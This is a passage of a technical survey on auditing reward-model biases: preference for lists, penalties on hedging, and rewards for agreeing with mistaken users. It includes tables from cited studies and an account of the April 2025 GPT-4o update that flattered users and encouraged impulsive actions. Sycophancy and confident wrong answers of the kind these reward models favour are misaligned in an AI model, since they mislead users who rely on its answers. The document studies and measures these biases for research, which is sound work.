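Average miscalibration across all features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. For structure, retraining reduced the reward models' skew toward lists by 10 points, which a developer who looked only at skew would have counted as a success, but miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With about 100 pairs, that rise could be chance, but it is what one would expect, because people already agreed with the preference for lists and the new training pairs include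 only examples in which the worse answer has the list.

### A judge's verdict and a majority of three

If a language model judge is the standard, the comparison cannot reveal preferences that the judge shares with the reward model. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly different voters favored structured formatting, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. In MultiPref, a dataset in which people and a language model voted on the same pairs, the value was 0.22 to 0.23 for human experts, 0.25 to 0.26 for other people, and 0.29 for GPT-4-Turbo. An auditor using a judge like GPT-4-Turbo could therefore fail to notice that a reward model favors formatting more than experts do. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, but Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often disagreed with human majorities when used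 as judges.

The measure that Findeis and colleagues use also depends on how many pairs differ in the feature, because it multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share that do. About 71% of Chatbot Arena pairs differ in formatting, but only 20% of PRISM pairs do. The value for PRISM therefore could not exceed 0.20, even if everyone always chose the more formatted answer.

Human majorities are a noisy standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as 67%, so three people choosing at random would average 75%. The rate was 85.7% for vagueness, 80.7% for structure and 77.3% for jargon, but only 71.9% for length. Many of the length verdicts might have gone the other way with three different people, so some of the reward models' disagreement with the majority on length is probably due to noise in the human verdicts.

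Taking a majority also exaggerates a common preference. If each person independently prefers the structured answer with probability 0.8, a majority of three prefers it with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

A Bradley-Terry reward model that had learned this probability perfectly would score the structured answer $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ points higher in every pair. Its skew would be 100%, even though it had the individual preferences exactly right. Skew and miscalibration use only the sign of the score difference, so neither can distinguish this model from one that scores lists ten points higher. The second model would push a policy towards lists much more strongly in reinforcement learning.

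An LLM judge is cheaper than human judges for the search. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their online workers a dollar per submission and needed 300 judgements for each feature. At that rate, human judgements on the 320 features that the automated search tests in one topic would cost $96,000, while judgements on the ten confirmed biases would cost $3,000. An auditor can therefore reasonably use a language model for the search and then ask people about the confirmed biases.

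The auditor must still decide which people to ask. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), an analysis of seven preference datasets, found that Reddit users like informality and jokes, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM dislike them, and that Chatbot Arena users tend to vote against refusals. One of the reward model's ten confirmed biases is a preference for refusals that go on to describe the mistakes that get people caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly judged that addition unfavorably, but voters who dislike refusals might well have preferred it, and by their standard the reward model's preference would not be a bias.

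## Hedging compared with correct and with incorrect answers

Whether hedging helps the reader depends on whether the answer is correct, whereas a list suits most how-to guides even if their steps are wrong. "I think" gives the reader a useful warning before a wrong answer, but before a right one it may make them doubt something they could have relied on. An auditor therefore has to know which hedged answers were correct to find out whether a reward model scores hedged answers too low.

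### Four answers to one question

Fein and colleagues compare four responses to the same question. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, they are:

- C, correct: "The answer is Canberra."
- C+U, correct and hedged: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra."
- I+U, incorrect and hedged: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney."
- I, incorrect: "The answer is Sydney."

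They propose that a reward model capable of answering the question should score the responses in this order:

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

Suppose reward model A subtracts a point for any hedge and gives the four responses 4, 3, −1 and 0 points, in the order of the list. Reward model B subtracts a point for hedging a correct answer but adds one for hedging a wrong answer, so it gives them 4, 3, 1 and 0. Only B follows the proposed order. An auditor adds the hedge to every answer in a dataset and averages the change in score.

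| Correct answers in the dataset | Average change, model A | Average change, model B | Pairs in which A follows the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | −1.0 | −0.8 | 90% |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 10% | −1.0 | +0.8 | 10% |

A's penalty for hedging is plainly a fault when most of the answers are wrong, but when most are correct, A looks nearly as sensible as B because the direct version usually deserves the higher score.

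Neither dataset shows whether a hedged correct answer still scores higher than a direct wrong one. If A subtracted five points for a hedge, "I think Canberra" would score −1 and "Sydney" would score 0, so best-of-N would return the wrong answer. The auditor has to compare answers that differ in both correctness and hedging to detect this.

### What five reward models prefer

Fein and colleagues ran these comparisons on the five reward models from their length tests. They used multiple-choice questions from GSM8K-MC (school maths), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (mixed tasks). They added the hedge with the fixed wording above instead of using a rewriter, so the rest of each answer stayed the same. The table shows how often each model scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it.

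| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

Overall, all five reward models prefer the direct wrong answer. The one exception in the table is AllenAI-Llama-8B, which usually prefers the hedged version on PlausibleQA. An auditor who tested it only on that dataset would miss how strongly it favors direct wrong answers in maths.

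Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On GSM8K-MC, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one in only 26.5% of cases, although it is the most accurate of the five models on RewardBench 2.

Length may account for some of this penalty, since the hedge adds seven words to a very short answer. The four recent models penalized padding in the maths test, while DeBERTa, which rewarded it, has the smallest hedging penalty. A control that replaced the hedge with seven neutral words would help separate the two effects. The experiment also tests only one phrase. A hedge that names a specific doubt, such as GPT-4's "as of my last update", might score differently.

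### Removing the hedging direction

To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues applied the probe method they had used for length to the difference between hedged and direct answers. After this correction, the average accuracy penalty for hedging a correct answer fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The models also scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the direct one much more often, in 43.6% to 82.9% of cases depending on the model and dataset.

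They then split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the direct answers correctly. The next table shows how often each model preferred the direct version of the *correct* answer, averaged over the four datasets with equal weight.

| Reward model | Knew the answer, before | Knew the answer, after | Did not know, before | Did not know, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 70% | 59% | 54% | 40% |
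| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99% | 63% | 91% | 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 97% | 68% | 92% | 48% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95% | 72% | 74% | 33% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 98% | 65% | 94% | 39% |

Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B usually scored the direct version higher, almost regardless of whether it knew the answer (98% and 94%). Afterwards, the gap between the two rates was 26 points, so a strong general preference for directness had apparently hidden a weaker one that depends on knowledge. The result does not hold on GSM8K-MC, where both larger Skywork models still scored the direct version higher more than half the time when they didn't know the answer.

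The last column departs from the proposed order, which puts C above C+U. Fein and colleagues still count it as an improvement because they intend the order only for questions the reward model can answer. On other questions, they want the model's preference for hedging to reflect its uncertainty.

The correction left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. In the 257 cases where it changed which response a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred responses at 3.29 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.40 for the others. The correction also changed the score differences between responses. For one Skywork model, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses fell from 20.2 to 5.2 points. In reinforcement learning, such a fall acts like a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

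### Confidence as a number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of testing reward models with stated confidence. They noticed that language models gave higher confidence ratings after reinforcement learning and suspected that the reward model was the cause. They took chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench, added a prompt asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and appended a random low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10) rating. When two copies of a response differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high rating, whether the response was chosen or rejected. When the chosen response had the low rating and the rejected response had the high rating, the models preferred the rejected response much more often than they did without ratings.

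Their first repair is to continue training the reward model on such copies. If $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and "high" and "low" the appended ratings, the loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,\text{high})-r(y_c,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,\text{low})-r(y_r,\text{high})\big).$$

The first term rewards confidence in chosen responses, and the second rewards doubt in rejected ones. But a rejected response may still be correct, because it was only judged worse than another response. Leng and colleagues found that both responses in a maths pair often reach the same answer in different ways, so when a dataset had quality scores, they kept only pairs with a large gap between the scores.

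Training Llama3-8B with the repaired reward model instead of the original, on the same prompts, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 74.3% to 77.0% and reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.4 points. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean more informative confidence ratings. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the gap was 12.1 points, compared with 17.3 after ordinary training, but the ratings were slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.557 instead of 0.582, where 0.5 is guessing). Lower confidence on every answer would have this effect.

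Their second repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training. With $\hat r$ for the score of the response without its rating, $\bar r$ for a running average of recent scores, and $s$ for the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

$$\hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

Confidence raises the reward of a response that scores above the average and lowers it otherwise. The average is taken over many prompts, so a prompt's offset can change whether confidence raises or lowers the reward. If the average is 5, a response with a score of 3 and a confidence of 0.9 loses 1.6 points. If the prompt's offset adds 4 to that score, the response gains 1.6 points instead.

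Fein and colleagues simplified the test by appending "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recording which version the reward model scored highest. They calculated the correlation between the preferred level and whether the model ranked the correct answer first. They also varied the strength of the correction, $\alpha$. A value of 1 removes the confidence directions completely, 0.5 halves them, and 1.5 reverses them at half strength.

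| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Fully removing the direction more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. Fein and colleagues suggest that when a model's preference for confidence already reflects knowledge encoded in the model, removing the direction also removes that information. A developer therefore needs labelled questions to choose how much of the direction to remove from each model.

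### Hedges in preference data

Some earlier evidence did not control for correctness. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used the DeBERTa reward model to score openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them. Plain openings averaged 4.03 points, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human preference data used to train that model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, which the paper interprets as annotators' bias against uncertainty. But if hedged texts were wrong more often, annotators who cared only about correctness would produce the same difference.

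Hedged answers are not always more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. *MRI-Eval* (2026) found that hedging predicted errors no better than chance in 5,460 answers by four language models to questions about MRI scanning. Penalizing hedges in that dataset would not help a reward model identify the wrong answers.

Another dataset shows the opposite relationship. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined GPT-4V's ratings of paired responses about images, keeping only pairs of similar length. The preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the others. They may also have been more accurate, although the paper reports that LLM judges can favor wordier, more hedged responses even when the visual content is the same. By contrast, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested,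 including GPT-4o, marked hedged answers down.

### Hedging and vagueness

Hedging differs from vagueness. "Regular exercise probably reduces visceral fat" is specific despite its hedge, while "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" is vague without any hedge. Reward models tend to favor vagueness, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this may be because annotators penalize vague statements less, since they are harder to prove wrong.

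A policy that is uncertain of an answer could then get a higher reward by being vague than by expressing its uncertainty. If an auditor prompts a language model to make responses "less certain" and it also makes them vaguer, the reward for vagueness may hide the penalty for hedging.

### Is this the right order when the evidence is uncertain?

A policy has to decide whether to hedge before it knows if its answer is right. Suppose the answer is right with probability $p$. Let $a = r(C)-r(C{+}U)$ be the cost of hedging a correct answer and $b = r(I{+}U)-r(I)$ the gain from hedging a wrong one. On average, hedging pays if

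$$(1-p)\,b > p\,a, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p < \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

A policy should hedge when it is less than 91% sure if the scores are 4, 3.9, 1 and 0, but only when it is less than 9% sure if they are 4, 3, 0.1 and 0. Both sets of scores satisfy the proposed order, so a reward model can pass the test and still train a policy to hedge almost always or almost never.

Training results for saying "I don't know", a more drastic choice than hedging, also depend on the size of the gaps between rewards, even when the order of the rewards stays the same. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small language model on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of about 3, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when accuracy is above 75%. The model soon passed that level and kept answering 94% of the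 time. With a penalty of about 9, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only about 80%, and it stopped answering.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out what else a reward needs when a model states its confidence $c$ as a number. One of their conditions is that the expected reward is highest when $c$ equals $p$. A reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) meets it, giving $1-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. The expected reward is

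$$p\big(1-(1-c)^2\big)-(1-p)c^2 = 2pc-c^2,$$

which peaks at $c=p$. Doubling both squared terms leaves the peak in place but creates a new problem. A policy that is 40% sure and honest about it then expects −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The proposed order would catch this fault, because a correct answer with zero confidence now scores −1, below the wrong one.

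These rewards require a known right answer, but many of the prompts used with reward models don't have one. If two symptoms make one diagnosis 60% likely, a doctor who states it as certain has overclaimed even if the diagnosis is correct. Under the proposed order, the certain statement should still score at least as high as the hedged one. The honesty rubric in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, instead puts correct, confident answers and precisely expressed uncertainty in the same category. That seems the better standard for unsettled questions, though an auditor then needs to estimate how much uncertainty the evidence supports.

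Hedging also affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on plain and confident statements about equally often, nearly 90% of the time, but looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the AI's wrong turns reduced people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34% and did not significantly change acceptance of the correct turns. When the AI's own uncertainty determined which turns were hedged, acceptance of its unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%.

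Simply rewarding hedges would not reproduce the first result, because a policy could then hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, guards against this by allowing more hedges in longer captions and cutting the reward by about 10% for each hedge over the limit. This penalty limits how often the policy hedges, but the policy can learn where to hedge only if the reward also depends on whether its claims are right.

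## Sycophancy compared with different honest answers

An auditor can add a hedge to an answer without changing what it claims. Agreement with a mistaken user is harder to isolate because it also makes the answer wrong. The auditor has to compare the agreeing answer with some honest answer, which can also differ from it in length, explanation and tone.

### Replies to one mistaken belief

A user writes that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. A sycophantic reply confirms this and adds a fluent explanation about distance and heat. If a reward model gives 3 points for an explanation, 2 for the correct cause of summer and 1 for agreeing with the user, this reply scores 4.

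| Reply it is compared with | Score | Lead of the sycophantic reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare correction: "I don't think that's right." | 2 | +2 |
| Full correction: explains the tilt of the Earth's axis | 5 | −1 |
| Neutral: explains how crops grow in summer and ignores the claim | 3 | +1 |
| Mere disagreement: explains, wrongly, that the Sun burns hotter in summer | 3 | +1 |

Agreement is worth 1 point in this function. The sycophantic reply scores 2 points more than the bare correction because it also gains 3 points for its explanation and loses 2 for being wrong. An auditor who used only bare corrections would overestimate the reward for agreement, and one who used only full corrections might not notice it.

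The last two rows give the right number only because the function is so simple. A real neutral reply does not address the user's point, and a reward model may penalize that. A reply that wrongly disagrees with the user is not an honest answer.

### Bare and full corrections

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the first two of these comparisons with the reward model Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions, including the one about summer, and had a language model write a persuasive paragraph in favor of each.

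The reward model scored the sycophantic paragraph above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a full correction above the sycophantic paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it still scored the sycophantic paragraph higher 45% of the time.

The 95% is weak evidence of a preference for agreement. The bare corrections were three stock sentences, such as "That seems wrong to me." Although Sharma and colleagues always used the highest-scoring one, almost any informative paragraph might have outscored it.

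The 45% comes from a fairer comparison, since the same language model wrote both paragraphs. But Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 versions of the sycophantic paragraph and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest, and they did not select the full corrections this way. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 4,096 lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. They chose the best sample to imitate a highly capable sycophantic policy, so the result shows how well the reward model resists such a policy, not which of two equally polished answers it would score higher. The hardest group has only 33 misconceptions, one of which is that snake oil is a fake remedy, which many people would accept as true.

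Five crowd workers also compared each sycophantic paragraph with its paired full correction, without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The workers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so the experiment tested whether they could recognize a false argument, not whether they liked being agreed with.

Sharma and colleagues then had the Claude 2 reward model pick the best of 4,096 responses from a language model instructed to be sycophantic. The responses it picked were more truthful than unselected ones, but less truthful than those it picked when its input began with a user's request for accurate answers. Whether the reward model reduced or increased sycophancy therefore depends on which of these two sets of responses is the baseline.

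On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic. An ideal selector, which always picks a truthful response if there is one, would have reduced this to about 25%. The reward model therefore selected a sycophantic response in about two thirds of the cases where a truthful one was available. Some of these failures may be due only to the larger number of sycophantic responses, because the best of thousands can easily outscore a handful of truthful ones.

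### Agreement in human choices

To find out whether the preference for agreement came from people, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. With $\phi_i$ equal to 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are tied, they fitted

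$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

The model predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs remained among the most predictive features when part of the data or one of the other features was left out. But no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to 0.24 points of Bradley-Terry reward.

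This effect is much smaller than the 95% suggests, partly because the reference is different. The regression compares responses that match on all other features, including truthfulness. When the user is mistaken, few real pairs differ in agreement but match on truthfulness, so the estimate relies on the assumption that the effects of agreement and truthfulness add up. The feature also covers agreement with users who were right.

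*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of agreement. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

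| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits the results from HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. It fits the Chatbot Arena results less well, since the gap there was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The two responses in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different language models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways.

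They also point out that if most users in the training data are right, people will tend to choose answers that agree with the user, and the reward model may learn to favor agreement whether or not the user is right.

### Changing the user's message

Instead of looking for a matching honest answer, an auditor can keep the answers fixed and change what the user says. Let $x_0$ be a plain question and $x_s$ the same question with "I think the answer is Sydney" added. The auditor can't simply compare the score of "The answer is Sydney" under the two prompts, because each prompt has its own offset. But the offsets cancel if the auditor also scores "The answer is Canberra" under both. With $y_1$ for the suggested answer and $y_2$ for the other, the effect of the suggestion is

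$$\big[r(x_s,y_1)-r(x_s,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x_0,y_1)-r(x_0,y_2)\big].$$

Fein and colleagues made this kind of comparison using rankings. They took the five reward models and four multiple-choice datasets from their hedging tests, added either a wrong or a right suggested answer to the user's message, and recorded how often each reward model scored that answer highest. The competing answers are short and have the same form, so explanation and polish don't affect the ranking.

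They counted only questions on which the reward model had scored the right answer highest without a suggestion. A reward model that ignores suggestions would therefore agree with 0% of the wrong suggestions and 100% of the right ones. The last column of the table gives the average for the questions they left out, with the four datasets weighted equally.

| Reward model | Agrees with wrong suggestion, knew the answer | Agrees with right suggestion, knew the answer | Agrees with right suggestion, did not know |
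| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 44% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 47% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 44% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 82% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 39% |

Without the restriction, a reward model could appear sycophantic just because it makes mistakes. Suppose a model is unaffected by suggestions and gets 70% of four-option questions right. If the user suggests one of the three wrong answers at random, it will match the answer the model scores highest on a third of the questions the model gets wrong, so the model will seem to agree with 10% of wrong suggestions. If the user always suggests the most plausible wrong answer, the figure could approach 30%. The model would also agree with only 70% of right suggestions, which would make it look stubborn even though the figure just reflects its accuracy.

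The restriction also excludes the cases where agreement helps. If Skywork-Qwen-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B were each right on 70% of questions without a suggestion, they would agree with right suggestions about 80% and 94% of the time over all questions, compared with 95.9% and 99.6% in the restricted test. Most of the gap between 80% and 94% comes from questions the models would otherwise get wrong, where AllenAI-Llama-8B agrees with right suggestions much more often.

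DeBERTa had ranked the right answer first on all of these questions, but it did so only 60.2% of the time when the user suggested that answer. Agreement with the user cannot explain this drop. DeBERTa may have ranked many of the right answers first by chance, and any added sentence might have changed its ranking. Some of its 63.3% agreement with wrong suggestions could have the same cause. A control that adds an irrelevant sentence to the question would show how much.

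### Why the correction costs useful agreement

Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias with the probe method they had used for length and hedging. They took the average difference between answers that repeat the user's suggestion and answers that give something else, so the reference was simply disagreement. In the BigBench results below, "harmful" means accepting a wrong suggestion when the model knew the answer, and "useful" means accepting a right one when it didn't.

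| Reward model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Useful, before | Useful, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 68.7% | 64.6% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% | 30.2% | 65.9% | 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% | 17.7% | 35.9% | 16.0% |

Across all 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, harmful agreement never fell without useful agreement falling too.

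A simple model explains most of this. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus $a$ to any answer that matches the user's suggestion, and that without the suggestion, its top-scoring answer leads the suggested answer by a margin $m$. If $a > m$, the suggested answer becomes the top-scoring one. This switch is harmful if the original top answer was right, and useful if it was wrong and the suggestion was right. The same bonus causes both kinds of switch, so lowering it prevents both. A correction that prevented only the harmful switches would have to depend on whether the suggestion is right, and a direction that separates agreement from disagreement does not contain that information.

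After the correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B's useful agreement on BigBench collapsed, while its harmful agreement hardly changed. On the maths questions of GSM8K-MC, useful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, and harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. A smaller bonus would not explain these results, so the correction must have removed something else as well, perhaps part of what the model uses to recognize right answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is "co-linear with useful signals" inside these reward models, meaning that the two lie along the same direction.

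### Endorsements are shorter

Open-ended answers that agree with the user can also differ in length from those that don't. Lamparth and colleagues measured this on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 14,375 answers from eight language models, all responding to posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. An LLM judge had labelled whether each answer endorsed what the poster did.

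Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), or roughly 20 words, after adjusting for the language model and the post. Without adjusting for the post, the difference was 73.3 characters, apparently because posts that drew more endorsements also drew longer answers.

The language models had also given a one-word verdict on each post in a separate query. Answers from models whose verdict favored the poster were 15.0 characters shorter, but the interval ran from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer, so there was no reliable link between verdict and length. The verdict and the endorsement label matched for only 72.1% of answers. A model can give a harsh verdict in one query and a sympathetic answer in another. The endorsement label is more relevant to length because it describes the answer that Lamparth and colleagues measured.

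On these posts, the critical answers are longer than the endorsing ones. An auditor who compares them will therefore overestimate a reward model's preference for agreement if the model gives long answers lower scores, and underestimate it if the model gives them higher scores. With the bare corrections, the sycophantic answer is the longer one, a paragraph compared with a short sentence for the honest answer.

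This correlation doesn't show that shortening answers would make them more sycophantic. In Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment, a length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy abandoned a right answer when the user objected.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests it had run before the release:

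- Offline evaluations measured maths, coding, chat performance and personality on fixed datasets.
- Safety evaluations mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide.
- Experts spent time talking to the new model and judged how it felt to use.
- A small share of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their usage.

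The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user feedback. None of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

The user trial compared the new model with the old one by how much users liked each. This can't detect sycophancy if users like being agreed with. A thumbs-up is even less informative than a side-by-side choice, because the user rates one answer without seeing an honest alternative. The update had also added these ratings to training as a reward signal, so the trial partly relied on the same kind of feedback used in training.

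OpenAI also tests many adjustments separately before combining them. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model sycophantic, partly by weakening the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Testing one change against the old model cannot reveal such a combined effect. Similarly, when length and formatting reinforce each other, comparison with a plain baseline misses part of the reward for length.

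Sharma and colleagues had already released a more suitable comparison in 2023. Their test asks a model for feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, first without any stated opinion and then with the user saying that they like or dislike it. Because the text stays the same, feedback that becomes warmer when the user likes it shows sycophancy directly. This test could have revealed the flattery, but probably not the encouragement of impulsive decisions, where the honest answer depends on the user's situation.

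## Explaining one preference against one rival response

The audits described so far estimate how a feature affects a reward model's scores on average. A developer who sees a reward model prefer a strange response usually wants to know why that response beat a particular rival. Two methods for explaining this edit both responses and score them again. Their explanations depend on the losing response as much as on the winning one.

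### Edits that flip a preference

Suppose a reward model prefers $y_+$ to $y_-$. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had GPT-4o edit the winner to make it worse, or the loser to make it better, on each of 15 attributes such as clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. GPT-4o first picked out the words that bear on the attribute and then centered the edit on them, which kept the change small. The reward model scored the edited response, and Jiang and colleagues compared it with the other original. An edited winner $y_+'$ is a counterfactual if the preference flips,

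$$r(x,y_+') < r(x,y_-),$$

and a semifactual if the preference stays the same. From a counterfactual, the reader learns that this one change would have reversed the verdict. From a semifactual, the reader learns that the response would have won even with the change.

In one example, one response refused to give private information about a phone number, and the other tried to find out about its owner. Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both scored the refusal higher. The first model's preference reversed when GPT-4o made the refusal less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive, while the second model's did not. The edits for sensitivity and informativeness reversed both models' preferences. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the reasons for the second model's preference were more trustworthy.

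That may be right, but a flip also depends on the size of the winner's lead. An edit that lowers the winner's score by 1 point flips the preference against a rival that is 0.5 points behind, but not against one that is 3 points behind. The first reward model's preferences might have flipped more often just because the winner's lead was smaller. If the rival scores far below the winner, the edits produce only semifactuals, no matter which attributes affect the reward model's scores.

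The attribute names also don't specify the direction of an edit. For example, GPT-4o was told to make a response worse "in terms of" verbosity, which could mean padding it or cutting useful detail. A flip then shows that verbosity mattered, but not whether more words or fewer would raise the reward model's score.

Individual edits can still reveal preferences that nobody thought to test. GPT-4o inserted "the hell" into a reply to a question about betting on dog fights, and the score went up. Jiang and colleagues then tested the phrase on 110 replies. The worst of five reward models scored the ruder version higher 75% of the time, compared with 30% for the NCSOFT model from the length tests and 15% for a Skywork model.

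Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, object that GPT-4o writes these edits without guidance from the reward model under study. In their tests, attribute edits found bad responses that scored too high but failed to find good responses that scored too low. Their method uses the reward model's scores to guide the choice of each word in a new response. It finds both kinds of error but doesn't name a feature that explains the incorrect score.

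### Adding a feature to the loser and removing it from the winner

*RewardExplainer* replaces the fixed list with open-ended descriptions, called mechanisms, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." It trains a small language model, the explainer, to write them.

1. GPT-4o reads 4,825 pairs of responses and proposes mechanisms that may explain why one scored higher. The explainer learns to imitate these proposals.
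2. The explainer proposes several mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs.
3. A language model checks that the winner shows the behavior and the loser does not, or shows it much less, and marks the relevant words.
4. GPT-5.4-mini adds the behavior to the loser and removes it from the winner, with an instruction to leave everything else alone.
5. The reward model scores both edited responses. A mechanism passes if the loser's score rises and the winner's score falls.
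6. The explainer trains on the results with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred outputs more likely than rejected ones. The preferred outputs are mechanisms that passed, and the rejected ones are an equal number that did not.

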